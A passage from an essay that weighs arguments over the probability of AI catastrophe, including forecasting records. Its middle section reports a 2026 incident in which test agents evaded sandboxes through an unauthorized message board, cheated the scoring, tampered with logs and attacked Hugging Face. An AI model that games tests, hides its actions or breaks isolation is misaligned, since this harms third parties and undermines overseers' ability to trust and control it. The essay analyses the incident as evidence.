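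Doomers object that a balanced tone hides a high risk. If Irving is right, "neither doom nor safety is established" is true only as it would be of a coin toss. A surgeon who said the same about an operation with even odds of survival would be leaving out the odds, which the patient most needs to know. Uncertainty about the right figure is also no reason to favour the low estimates. Someone who gives equal weight to 1 percent and 50 percent should have a p(doom) of 25.5 percent, which most people would consider alarming. I see no good answer for defenders of the middle position, except to drop the suggestion that an uncertain risk must be moderate.

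Critics on the other side still complain, as critics of the extinction statement did, that such talk draws attention away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. The industry has spread the story, but Bostrom was writing about the paperclip maximizer in 2003, more than a decade before OpenAI existed. And if, as Lennard reports, opposition to present harms was growing across party lines while executives were talking about extinction, the talk can't have crowded it out completely.

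People who hold the middle position can still support actions whose drawbacks are small enough to make them worthwhile even at a low p(doom). Some people reach similar conclusions without fearing superintelligence at all. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, wants outside intervention because the laboratories run reckless experiments and neglect common-sense safety protocols. But the middle position doesn't settle whether to halt the most advanced research for years. A halt would sacrifice a great deal, so the answer depends on whether the risk is nearer 1 percent or 50, and the middle position leaves that open.

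### The Hugging Face attack

The most detailed evidence about AI agents escaping control comes from the OpenAI breach of July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

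OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

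This supports part of the doomer case. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, but they did it to get a good score, and they cooperated across barriers their makers had relied on. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the investigators found no plan to seize power or harm people. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's page on LessWrong.

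The sceptic in the worked example put the chance of harmful goals at 0.1. If an attack like this is twice as likely in a world where superintelligence would have harmful goals as in one where it would not, the odds of harmful goals rise from 1:9 to 2:9. The probability of harmful goals then rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent, and the sceptic's p(doom) from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent. This is a large increase for one incident, but it would not turn a sceptic into a doomer.

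A better estimate would require knowing whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine this and to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. One commenter on LessWrong criticized OpenAI's restrictive terms for the six-day visit and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash. Independent investigation is one precaution that people who hold the middle position can support, since the burden is small and it would be useful even if the risk of extinction were tiny.

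### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a p(doom), but people can score forecasts of AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd did this for the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

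Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed that in July, with $100 billion. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Models had reached 94 percent by September.

These results undermine any low p(doom) that depends on slow progress. They are not direct evidence about whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals or whether people could stop it. If the sceptic in the worked example raised the chance of superintelligence from 0.5 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, their p(doom) would rise only from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. Faster progress might raise the other two probabilities too, because it leaves researchers less time to find faults and governments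 less time to agree on rules.
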